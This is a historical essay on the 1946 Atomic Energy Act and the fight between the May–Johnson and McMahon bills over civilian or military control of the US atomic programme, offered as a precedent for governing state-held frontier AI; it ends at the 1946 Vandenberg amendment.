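# Civilian or military control of the atom: the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and its lessons for a state-held frontier AI

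## What there was to control in the autumn of 1945

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the United States' atomic programme from the Army to a new body of five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and ten months after the first of two rival bills reached Congress. It is one of the few cases of a democratic state taking outright ownership of a technology it thought too dangerous for private hands. That makes it a natural precedent for deciding what rules should apply if a government, rather than a company, comes to hold the most capable AI models.

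The argument in Congress turned on what the Army had in its possession when the war ended, and very little of that was bombs.

### Fissile material

A material is fissile if its atomic nuclei split when neutrons strike them and, in splitting, throw off enough new neutrons to split more nuclei. With enough of the material in one place the process multiplies within a fraction of a second, and the energy comes out as an explosion. The bombs of 1945 used two such materials, plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. (The Act has its own term for them, "fissionable material".)

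Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb. Only one part in 140 is uranium-235, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. Ordinary chemical processes cannot separate the two because they are the same element. They differ by three neutrons in a nucleus of more than 230 particles, and engineers had to sort the atoms by that small difference in weight. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee they tried three methods at once. One plant bent beams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms curve more tightly. Another pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A much smaller plant relied on the isotopes' tendency to drift apart between a hot wall and a cold one.

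Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing a neutron. The Army therefore built three large reactors (then called "piles") at Hanford in Washington State, irradiated uranium in them and extracted the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium is a different element from uranium. The expensive parts were the reactors and the separation plants, which had to handle intensely radioactive material.

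The Manhattan Project produced fissile material slowly at first. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructed its output from declassified graphs. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 80%, almost exactly the total Oak Ridge had shipped by 17 July 1945, three weeks before the attack. Wellerstein estimates that a second bomb of the same design would not have been ready until mid-September. The Nagasaki design needed only about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and Hanford had separated roughly 44 kilograms by the end of September and 102 by the end of the year. Wellerstein read the plutonium figures from a barely legible microfilm copy, so any of them could be off by a kilogram or more.

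The Manhattan Project's spending shows that the difficulty lay mostly at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total to the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion in dollars of the time, and the two sites account for more than four-fifths of it. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed and built the bombs, cost $74 million, or about 4%.

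Meanwhile, knowledge of how a bomb worked was getting out. The government published a general technical account, the Smyth Report, six days after Hiroshima, and Gosling notes that Soviet intelligence had been receiving information from inside the project since 1942. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime research effort, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. But a country that knew how a bomb worked still had to build its own plants like Hanford to make one, so the plants and their output were the part of the programme most worth controlling. Officials guarded the production figures closely for the same reason. As Wellerstein points out, anyone who knew them could estimate how many bombs the United States was able to make.

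### What the Manhattan District owned

The Manhattan District, an Army organisation under General Leslie Groves, built and ran the wartime bomb programme. At its peak, according to Gosling, the programme employed about 130,000 people and was comparable in plant and labour force to the American car industry. The government owned the main sites, but companies and universities operated them under contract. In its initial report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) counted more than 5,000 direct employees of the District, including soldiers and civilians, and more than 50,000 people on the contractors' payrolls.

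| Site | Work | Operator at the end of 1946 | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (59,000 acres) | Separating uranium-235; nuclear research | Tennessee Eastman, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, Monsanto | $1,188 million |
| Hanford, Washington (nearly 400,000 acres) | Making plutonium | General Electric | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (45,000 acres) | Designing weapons | University of California | $74 million |

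The Manhattan Project also had university laboratories, the largest of them in Chicago, and many research contracts. When Truman later ordered the transfer to the Commission, he listed patents, drawings, technical data, leases and contracts alongside the material and the weapons.

In the autumn of 1945 Groves was already shrinking the Manhattan Project. He shut the small thermal plant at Oak Ridge on 9 September, put part of the electromagnetic plant on standby, and closed one of Hanford's two chemical separation areas but kept its three reactors running. More than 10,000 workers left as the war ended. Los Alamos had orders to produce a stockpile of weapons, and the Army moved weapons assembly to Sandia Base in Albuquerque.

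That stockpile was tiny. Brookings counts four devices by the end of August 1945, three of which the Army had already exploded, one in the New Mexico test and the others over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Sources disagree about the number at the end of the year. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists two weapons for 1945 and nine for 1946, while Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists six and eleven. Either count was far below what the Army Air Forces requested from Groves in September 1945, which was at least 123 bombs and ideally 466.

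The United States had far more bomb material than bombs. According to Wellerstein's figures, Hanford had separated about 269 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1946. The Army had used about 24 kilograms of that in the war and in two tests at Bikini Atoll, and the rest was enough for about forty bombs of the Nagasaki type, several times the number in the stockpile. There was also more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium. A law that covered only finished bombs would have left out most of this material.

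### Why wartime authority could not simply continue

Congress had never passed a law setting up the Manhattan District. The Commission told Congress in January 1947 that the District had operated "largely upon the wartime powers of the President". Groves's contracts relied on special powers that an executive order of December 1941 had given to the Secretary of War. Control of uranium supplies came from the War Production Board, which was also created for the war. Such powers last only as long as the emergency, and a permanent government monopoly over a new source of energy needed a firmer basis. A month after it took over, the Commission was still reviewing the arrangements it had inherited to see which would suit peacetime.

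Until 6 August 1945 there was also no public argument about who should run the project, because the public did not know it existed. After Truman's announcement, Congress could hardly go on funding it without examining it. Many of the scientists, above all at Chicago and Oak Ridge, had put up with military rules for the sake of the war and expected to publish and talk freely again once it was over.

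In July 1945, before the first atomic test, the Interim Committee was already working on a draft of a peacetime law on atomic energy. Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired this secret panel, and its draft became the May–Johnson bill.

### What "control" means

People who argued about "control" of the atom often meant different things by it. The word covers at least five questions, and their answers in the autumn of 1945 were as follows.

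1. Who owns the fissile material and the plants that make it? The United States government did, through the War Department.
2. Who runs production? Groves set the programme, and contractors carried it out.
3. Who has custody of the finished weapons, meaning physical possession of them or of their nuclear parts? The Army did.
4. Who may order their use? The President, though the wartime practice was looser than that answer suggests.
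5. Who oversees the people who own, make, keep and may use them? Almost nobody outside the executive branch.

The attacks on Japan show why custody of the bombs should be distinguished from authority to use them. Groves wrote the bombing order, and Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, issued it on 25 July 1945. It directed an Army Air Forces unit to attack one of four cities "after about" 3 August, as soon as the weather allowed. The order therefore let the men who held the bombs choose the day and which of the listed cities to attack. On 10 August, when word arrived that Japan would surrender if the emperor kept his position, Truman put a third attack on hold. The Army kept its weapons after that, but it could no longer decide on its own to drop them.

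"Civilian control" is ambiguous too. It can mean civilian management, in which civilians hold the material, run the laboratories and decide what to build. It can also mean presidential command, in which an elected civilian gives the orders and the armed forces obey, whoever manages the plants. The wartime programme was under presidential command but not civilian management. A general, Groves, ran it, but he answered to Stimson, a civilian, who answered to Truman, and the bombing stopped when Truman ordered it to.

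These two kinds of civilian control can conflict. If Congress gives the bombs to a board of civilians whom the President may dismiss only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty, management is fully civilian, but a President who needs a weapon in a crisis has to get it from people he cannot freely remove. If the Army keeps everything and the President can relieve any officer at will, his command is complete, but he may know only what his generals choose to tell him, with no civilian body that has the standing or the technical knowledge to contradict them. Someone who feared generals and someone who feared an unaccountable board could therefore both correctly claim to be defending civilian control.

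Acting as both President and Commander in Chief, Truman eventually signed the order that moved the programme to civilian managers. If the Secretary of War wanted to keep an item of property and the Atomic Energy Commission objected, the order left the decision to Truman.

### From the first test to the handover

The dates in the table come from Gosling, from the Commission's initial report and, for the votes in Congress, from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

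| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The Army explodes the first atomic device in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 3 October 1945 | The May–Johnson bill, drafted in the War Department, goes to Congress |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill |
| 1 June 1946 | The Senate passes the McMahon bill |
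| 1 and 25 July 1946 | The Manhattan District tests two more bombs at Bikini Atoll |
| 20 July 1946 | The House passes the bill |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs it as the Atomic Energy Act |
| 28 October 1946 | Truman names the five members of the Commission |
| 13 November 1946 | The Commission holds its first formal meeting |
| 1 January 1947 | The Commission takes over the programme |

Five months passed between the signing of the Act and the handover to the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman took almost three of them to choose the commissioners, who then had to leave their other jobs and spent two weeks touring the plants. The War Department agreed to keep running the Manhattan District in the meantime. The Army therefore managed the atomic programme for some sixteen months after the war ended, although for the last five the law already assigned the job to a civilian commission.

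### The terms for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer produces them by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Frontier AI is state-held when a government owns or holds the weights, whoever built the model. The five questions of 1945 apply to it almost unchanged: who owns the weights and the compute, who runs the training, who has custody of the copies, who may order the model into use, and who oversees all of these people.

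## The May–Johnson bill, 1945

The May–Johnson bill was the War Department's attempt to settle who should own, run and oversee the atomic programme after the war. It would have put almost everything, from uranium ore to research laboratories, under a single commission of nine people. On 3 October 1945, the day the bill reached Congress, Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy, but he abandoned the bill before the end of the year. Critics called it a plan for military control. However, its text provided for a civilian commission and civilians first proposed it, so the charge needs checking against the bill's contents and origins.

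### From the Bush–Conant proposal to a draft

Groves did not like to spend the Manhattan District's money on anything that would not help win the war, so much of the peacetime planning began elsewhere. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory's work, commissioned a report on postwar atomic energy. The Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves, commissioned another from the physicist Richard Tolman. Both reports recommended a comprehensive government-funded programme with military, scientific and industrial branches. In July 1944 Bush and Conant, with their colleague Irvin Stewart, wrote a proposal for a law. Conant gave it to Stimson in September, and later to the Interim Committee. In June 1945 the committee asked one of its members, Stimson's assistant George Harrison, to prepare a bill.

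Harrison brought in two lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a private attorney who advised the War Department. They started from Bush and Conant's proposal and modelled the new organisation on the Manhattan Project. They wanted experts to control atomic energy with as little political interference as possible, so their draft gave the commissioners indefinite terms and limited the President's power to remove them. Only people with technical qualifications could sit on the four advisory boards, which would cover military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine. An administrator and a deputy would run the organisation from day to day.

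The Interim Committee went through this draft on 19 July 1945. (Atomic Archive's copy of the minutes is dated 16 June, but Harrison read out cables about the result of the first atomic test, which took place on 16 July.) The four members present were Bush, Conant, Harrison and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Interim Committee, 1945). All four were civilians. Groves and Royall attended by invitation.

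The draft gave two of the nine seats to the Army and two to the Navy. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall defended the officers' seats, arguing that military uses made up most of the field and that Congress would probably act faster on a bill that reflected this. Harrison thought a military advisory board would protect the services well enough, as long as the President could turn the whole field over to the military in a war or a threatened emergency. Even Groves did not insist on seats for the services, though he wanted some members to have military experience. Bush and Conant largely got their way on this point, since the bill that reached Congress in October reserved no seats for officers.

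In the same meeting they raised several of the objections that other scientists would make in public three months later. Conant worried about the commission's sweeping powers over research. He thought university laboratories could be left free to experiment below some quantitative limit, and Compton suggested basing the limit on the amount of energy released. Bush wanted the bill to say that the commission would normally leave basic research to the universities. Otherwise, he pointed out, the bill would contradict his own plan for a national research foundation, which Senator Warren Magnuson was introducing as a bill that day. Bush also found the secrecy provisions too broad, and proposed that the law allow any publication that did not endanger national security. The others generally agreed that the United States might lose its lead if the law restricted publication too tightly.

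Other committee decisions made the commission more independent. Members would receive a daily allowance but no salary, to make the posts less open to political pressure. The commission could certify certain spending as necessary in the national interest, and would then not have to account for it in detail to the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power corporation, already had this privilege. Groves asked that the administrator work under general rules, without needing the commission's approval for each decision.

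The Interim Committee left the redrafting to two lieutenants, George Allan and George Duff, both lawyers from the Manhattan District. So Groves's own staff were drafting a bill whose principles civilians had set.

### The bill as introduced

After Hiroshima, Royall and Marbury no longer had to work in secret and consulted the Attorney General, the Army's chief lawyer and Bush's wartime research office. The draft reached Truman in August. The State Department objected that it was still trying to work out an international agreement on atomic energy.

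Accounts disagree about whether federal agencies approved the bill in advance. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* says the affected agencies approved it before Truman gave his support. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had approved it before it went to Congress. Both could be partly right if the departments commented on the August draft but nobody put the final text through the usual clearance.

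The bill proposed nine part-time commissioners with indefinite terms, whom the President could not freely remove. A full-time administrator and deputy administrator would run the programme under them, and the bill explicitly allowed both to be members of the armed forces. It also required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed.

The commission could acquire property, operate plants, do research and regulate every form of atomic energy, and it would make its own security and audit arrangements. It would hold all the raw materials, plants, technical information, patents and contracts connected with making fissile material.

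The bill set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for security breaches, according to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), a short history for the American Physical Society. *The May-Johnson Bill* instead lists ten years and $100,000, and the museum lists five years or $100,000. The larger fine may come from a different clause or from a copying error. By any of these accounts, a scientist who talked too freely risked years in prison under security rules that the commission itself would write.

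### One day of hearings

Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October. The Congressional Record (1945) lists thirteen bills introduced in the Senate that day. The Senate sent twelve to committees but left Johnson's, S. 1463, lying on the table, so no committee had charge of it. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold it up because he wanted a special committee of both houses to deal with atomic energy. According to *The McMahon Bill*, another page of the Atomic Archive history, he failed to get one, but in the meantime the bill made no progress in the Senate.

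May moved much faster. He had the bill referred to his own committee and held a hearing on 9 October, six days after introducing it. He planned only that one day but added a second after protests. The printed record, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), covers 9 and 18 October in 141 pages. That was a very short inquiry for a law that would put a new source of energy under a single federal body.

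The committee then revised the bill. By December it had reported a new version, H.R. 4566, with minority views from some members, as the catalogue entry for the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945) shows. The bill got through May's committee, but the full House did not vote on it, although the museum writes that it "sailed through the House".

### The case for the bill

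Groves, Bush and Conant told the House committee that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, supported them, arguing that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it". Bush granted that scientists who had just come through a terrible war had good reason to want to prevent another. But he said that in a world of rival nations, every country would try to catch up with something so powerful, and the United States needed to be strong. He therefore favoured a law for domestic control.

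There was also a practical reason for haste, as the wartime powers behind the Manhattan District would not last. Two months after Hiroshima, only the War Department had a complete bill ready.

There were also reasons for making the commission part-time, though it looks odd now. Groves thought more eminent people would agree to serve if the work was part-time. Royall and Marbury thought experts who did not depend on politicians for their jobs or salaries would make better decisions about a technical subject. On this view, the limits on the President's power to remove commissioners would keep him from packing the commission with political friends.

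Bush and Conant's record doesn't clearly support either side. In July they opposed the military seats, and each criticized the powers over research or secrecy, but in October they defended the bill. They may have thought that the redraft had met their main objections, or that an imperfect law was better than a long delay. Their support shows at least that a civilian who distrusted military control could find the October text acceptable.

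Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, was less comfortable with the bill. Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, published during the debate, says he supported it "halfheartedly". He accepted that some secrecy was necessary but did not want total control to become the pattern for the future, and he told Congress that gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics". Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, two other leading physicists on the project, also found the bill acceptable. Its scientific supporters were therefore mostly senior people who had worked closely with the Army and the government.

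### What the scientists objected to

Most of the opposition came from the laboratories at Chicago and Oak Ridge. The best-known opponents were Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, and Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen. They and Edward Condon, another physicist from the project, first attacked the procedure, calling the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". The *Chicago Sun* accused the War Department in a headline of trying to railroad the bill through Congress.

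Their complaints about the text were more serious. At the second hearing Szilard presented a petition from the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the Association of Oak Ridge Scientists. It argued that neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible to the President or to anyone else, and that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could hide from the public the policies people might want to criticise. I think the second argument is stronger, because it would have held even if the President had been able to dismiss every commissioner at will. Neither he nor Congress nor the press could have objected to a decision they did not know about.

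Scientists from several of the laboratories also complained that the bill told the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science but contained no method of enforcing these instructions, so everything would depend on who held the posts. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Levi, a law professor whom the Chicago group had enlisted, objected that the government should not support a bill that amounted to a judgement on how research is best done. Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, testified with Szilard on 18 October that the bill's strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

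Secrecy troubled the scientists most in their daily work. *Time* reported that they saw the bill's emphasis on it as reflecting the Army's view of the atom as mainly a weapon. A permanent law with prison terms would have covered results they expected to publish and conversations with foreign colleagues.

Many of them also wanted international control of atomic weapons, and Urey favoured a worldwide ban on making them. They feared that a law written around secrecy and defence would lead other governments to conclude that the United States meant to keep the bomb for itself. This was the weakest of their objections to the bill itself, because no domestic law could produce an international agreement, and the country needed rules for its own plants whether or not negotiations succeeded. Marbury had told the Interim Committee in July that the bill did not need to spell out any powers over international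 agreements.

### How they organised

The Army had helped to create its own opposition by gathering scientists from scattered universities at a few sites, where they were in close touch with one another. Garisto recounts that when the bill appeared, scientists at Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned colleagues in New York. The debate was fiercest at Los Alamos, because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer. On 16 October Willy Higinbotham, a physicist at the laboratory, wrote to the Chicago group that opinion was still divided.

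By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists formed a federation with a small office and one secretary, and their allies formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, supported them. In the House, Helen Gahagan Douglas of California argued that the public had to know more before its representatives acted.

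Some of the scientists were angrier than this lobbying suggests. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that a few talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. It also reported that the House committee, flooded with protests, was beginning to overhaul the bill.

The scientists' campaign clearly won the second hearing and probably pushed May's committee into its revisions. It did not cause the delay in the Senate, since Johnson's bill was already lying on the table on 3 October, before the scientists began campaigning. Vandenberg's hold gave them time. Their campaign did not reach Washington in force until the end of October, and without the hold it might have come too late.

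### Was it a military bill?

The usual view is that the bill gave the military too much power. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a reference site about nuclear command, gives this as the reason Congress and eventually Truman rejected it. According to the entry, scientists pressed the argument especially hard, while the Army approved of the bill and had helped draft it.

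On paper, the bill took the programme away from the Army. The new commission would have held the plants, the material and the information, and the bill reserved no seats on it for officers. If the Army had only wanted to keep what it had, it could have asked for much more.

The Army could have gained influence over the programme through the administrator's office. Nine commissioners who met from time to time could not have followed so large a programme in detail, so the full-time administrator would have made most of the decisions. Officers from the Manhattan District would have been obvious candidates for the post, because the Army had just spent three years running the country's only such programme. The critics took the rule about keeping the deputy informed as a further clue. They suspected that an Army officer would become administrator and a Navy officer his deputy, and that the rule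 was there to stop one service from hiding things from the other.

Accounts differ on how freely the bill would have let officers fill the two posts. According to the museum, civilians would normally have held both, and the President could have appointed officers only in certain circumstances, such as a security threat he had declared. If so, the clause resembled Harrison's suggestion in July that the President should be able to bring in the military in an emergency, and the Army's influence would have depended on a decision by an elected civilian. Accounts that follow the critics describe the bill as generally permitting officers to serve.

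Historians of the bill differ mainly in emphasis. Vincent Jones, in *Manhattan: The Army and the Atomic Bomb* (1985), the Army's official history, notes that the May–Johnson bill provided for civilian control too, and that it was McMahon who presented the contest as one between civilians and soldiers. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, in *The New World* (1962), trace the draft back to the proposal by Bush and Conant, two civilian scientists. Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*, gives more attention to the powerful administrator and deputy, and to the fear that they would dominate a part-time commission.

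None of these historians was a detached observer. Jones wrote for the Army. Hewlett was chief historian of the Atomic Energy Commission, and The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* reports that he himself said the Commission's officials could modify his text. SNAC's *Byron S. Miller Papers 1941-1946*, an archival catalogue, lists Byron Miller as having worked in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. The director of that White House office helped turn Truman against the bill.

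The label "military bill" fairly describes who drafted the May–Johnson bill and who might well have run the programme. It describes the commission poorly, and it misses the bill's most unusual feature, which was the administrator's independence from the President. Groves, through Stimson, had answered to a President who could dismiss them both. Under the bill, the administrator would have answered to part-time commissioners whom the President could not freely remove. A military officer in that post could have had more independence from elected civilians than Groves ever had. Banning officers would not have solved this problem, because a civilian administrator would have had the same independence.

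### Why Truman withdrew his support

Truman was less committed to the bill than its sponsors may have hoped. In a letter to McMahon the following February, Truman (1946) recalled that his message of 3 October had called for legislation "to fix a policy" on the domestic control of atomic energy. He could abandon the bill and still ask for such legislation.

John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman reasons to do so in an analysis of the bill's faults. According to the National WWII Museum, Snyder criticised the bill for neglecting research into peaceful uses and argued that a good law should rest on scientific ideas and expertise. The White House advisers also objected that the commission would escape presidential control. Truman would be answerable to the country for atomic energy, and for any decision to use the bomb, but he would have little control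 over the people in charge of the material and the plants, who would hold their posts indefinitely.

The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists had said much the same in their petition. They feared a commission that could hide its decisions and put scientists in prison, while the White House feared one that a President could not direct. Both complaints concerned the same provisions. Royall and Marbury had designed the commission to be independent so as to keep politics out of atomic energy, but this left it without a clear superior.

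It is hard to say how much each of these pressures influenced Truman. The museum's account mainly credits the testimony and the public outcry, but the objection about presidential control would have mattered to any President, even without a campaign.

The date of Truman's decision is less certain than the other dates here. Garisto puts it before the end of November, while *The McMahon Bill* places it only in late 1945, as support for the bill was eroding. McMahon introduced his rival bill on 20 December, and by 1 February 1946 Truman was writing to him with his views on it.

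## The McMahon bill in Congress, December 1945 to August 1946

Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat and former federal prosecutor, had been a senator for less than a year when he took up atomic energy, and he knew little about the subject. After Vandenberg failed to get a joint committee, McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee of its own, and he became its chairman on 22 October 1945. This took the subject away from the Senate's Military Affairs Committee, where Johnson was a senior member.

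The special committee was not friendly, though. Its eleven members included Johnson himself, Vandenberg, and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral and the other senator from Connecticut. According to *The McMahon Bill*, the committee held daily hearings on atomic energy until 20 December, when McMahon introduced S. 1717 as a substitute for the May–Johnson bill.

### Who drafted the bill

Many accounts credit McMahon with writing the bill. Time's *All Over Again*, published while his committee was still arguing, describes it as "drafted by" McMahon, the committee's chairman. The Nuclear Museum says he wrote it, and Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from one of the Oak Ridge plants, calls him its principal author.

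The better evidence suggests that the bill was drafted in the White House. Byron Miller was a lawyer in Snyder's Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, and SNAC lists drafts of the legislation among his papers, along with memoranda and notes on it. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, an article on Atomic Insights, a blog that favours nuclear power, describes him as one of the people most responsible for writing the law and getting it passed. Miller worked with James Newman, a colleague from the same office who also became counsel to McMahon's committee. Levi, the law professor who had helped the Chicago scientists attack the first bill, advised them. McMahon sponsored the bill, defended it in committee and decided how to present it to the public, but he did not draft it.

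Two of Snyder's staff had thus written the replacement for the bill he had criticised. So when Truman endorsed its main points six weeks after McMahon introduced it, he was largely agreeing with his own advisers. Miller was also describing his own work in his 1948 article on the law.

### What the first text offered

Both bills created a federal commission and gave it control of fissile material and the plants that made it. They differed in who would sit on the commission, who would run it from day to day, and how freely scientists could talk.

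| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time |
| Daily management | A powerful administrator and deputy | The commissioners themselves |
| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy | No exemption from the law that kept them out of civil office |
| Information | Commission's own security rules, with long prison terms | A section headed "Dissemination of Information" |

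The entry on serving officers depends on an 1870 statute under which an Army officer who took a civil office lost his commission. The War Department's lawyers had therefore written an exemption into their bill. Miller and Newman kept serving officers out by omitting the exemption from theirs.

The information section attracted scientists most. It separated basic research, which anyone could publish, from technical information about processes and weapons, which the commission would release more selectively. This answered the complaint that the earlier bill would have made it a crime for physicists to discuss their results. The President and the Bomb says that the original McMahon bill represented the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists, who wanted to promote research and openness.

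The first version of the bill also gave the commission custody of finished weapons. This went further than most of the scientists had campaigned for and caused more trouble with the Army than the rest of the bill.

### Why McMahon made it a contest between civilians and soldiers

Both bills provided for a civilian commission, but McMahon shrewdly presented the choice between them as one between civilian and military control.

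The real differences were hard to explain. Few voters would have written to a senator about whether commissioners should be part-time or how the President might dismiss them. But many Americans already distrusted standing armies, and they could apply that distrust to control of the atom without knowing any physics. McMahon's version of the question also let groups with little else in common support civilian control together, including trade unions, women's organisations, nuclear physicists and conservatives who disliked a powerful Army.

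McMahon also had a personal reason to want the atom treated as a civilian matter. It would then belong to his committee rather than to the Military Affairs Committees, whose members had written their own bill.

His framing made the amount of military participation the test of any text, so an opponent who wanted more could present himself as a moderate asking for a modest share. It also left secrecy aside. According to *Time*, McMahon's committee agreed from the start that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb and argued only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it, although scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep. A civilian commission could be as secretive as a general. Felix Morrow, a writer for the Trotskyist weekly *The Militant*, was one of the few people to make this point at the time. In *Brass Hats Scheme to Keep Control of Atomic Energy* (1946),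 he noted that the Congress of Industrial Organizations wanted full public information "subject to the retention of military secrets", and he argued that this exception would bring military control back. He wanted a workers' government rather than a better bill, but his objection doesn't depend on his politics, because whoever decides what is a military secret also decides what the public can learn.

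### The case against the bill

The committee opened hearings on the McMahon bill in January 1946. Its most important opponents were in Truman's own administration. They were Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy. They argued that the armed forces would have to fight with atomic weapons and so should share in decisions about developing and making them, though neither asked for the Army to keep the programme. In their view, a commission that no officer could join, and that had no duty to consult the services, might build the wrong weapons or too few.

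Groves went further, and *The McMahon Bill* lists four of his objections: the security provisions were weak, the military had too small a part, the commissioners would have to serve full-time, and civilians would have custody of the bombs. The last was the most practical. Someone has to assemble, guard and transport a weapon before an air force can drop it, and in 1946 most of the people who knew how were in the Army. If civilians held the bombs, a commander would have to get them from another agency when he needed them.

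The scientists who supported the bill replied partly by attacking Groves's record. When a member of a Senate committee asked Urey how much Groves had contributed to the atomic bomb, he answered, according to Morrow, "He didn't retard it more than 18 months." Urey was blaming compartmentalisation, the Army's rule that scientists working on one part of the project could not learn what others had found. Groves regarded the rule as his main protection against spies. Urey was a committed opponent, and nobody could measure the delay, but his complaint was serious. If the rule slowed research in wartime, when everyone accepted it, it would do more harm in peacetime, when scientists could leave.

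### Truman's letter

Truman (1946) publicly supported the bill in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, released on 2 February. He wrote that the commission should consist "exclusively of civilians", who could include former officers, and that its members should work full-time for the government. He linked the rule to a principle in American law since 1870, which the bill's drafters had also relied on.

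He also agreed with the bill on most other points. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material, and he thought the disadvantages of a monopoly were minor compared with the danger of letting anyone else own it. He therefore argued that nobody should hold private patents in that field. He thought private firms should be able to develop devices that used atomic energy, but that patent holders should have to license their inventions to others at a reasonable royalty. He also asked for real freedom of research, and for a commission that could carry out an international agreement as soon as there was one.

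He disagreed with the bill mainly on the number of commissioners. He preferred three because he thought larger groups were unwieldy, but the bill kept five.

Patterson and Forrestal were now arguing against a policy their own President had published, which weakened their position but did not stop them. Truman seems to have made no great effort to bring his departments into line. For two weeks the President, the scientists and most of the organised public supported the bill.

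### The Canadian spy ring

On 16 February news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and that the Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. Gouzenko had left the embassy in September 1945 with documents that exposed a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the governments concerned had kept the matter quiet since. McMahon called a closed session of his committee and summoned FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, Secretary of State James Byrnes, and Groves. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the wartime project, had passed information about it to Soviet agents.

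Many members of Congress concluded that the Soviet Union was systematically stealing atomic secrets and that a bill with a section on "dissemination" was badly timed. The conservatives on the committee retitled the section "Control of Information" and replaced the free circulation of basic research with a rule making all information about the design and making of atomic weapons secret unless the government releases it.

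The Nunn May case was ambiguous evidence about who should run the programme. Groves argued that compartmentalisation had worked because it kept the physicist from learning about every aspect of the bomb. But in a letter read on the Senate floor on 19 March, he admitted, by Morrow's account, that Nunn May had learned a great deal about how to build it. The leak had also happened while the Army ran the programme and its security, and nothing in the case showed that civilians would have been more careless.

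Opponents of military control, including the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, drew the stronger conclusion that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly for long. This argument had little effect in Congress, which could not recover what Nunn May had given away but could make future leaks a more serious crime.

It is difficult to show that the spy case changed any particular senator's vote, because the Senate later passed the bill by voice vote, which left no record of names. But the bill's text changed after the spy news. In December it had a liberal rule on information and no military body. By the end of March the committee had agreed to a strict rule on information and a military board with wide powers. The spy news is the obvious explanation for the information rule but only part of the explanation for the board,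 because Patterson, Forrestal and Groves had been asking for a larger military role before the arrests.

### The Vandenberg amendment

In March Vandenberg proposed adding a Military Liaison Board to the bill. Officers would sit on this board, and the commission would remain entirely civilian. Morrow reports that the committee approved the proposal by ten votes to one. McMahon, the committee's chairman, cast the only vote against it.

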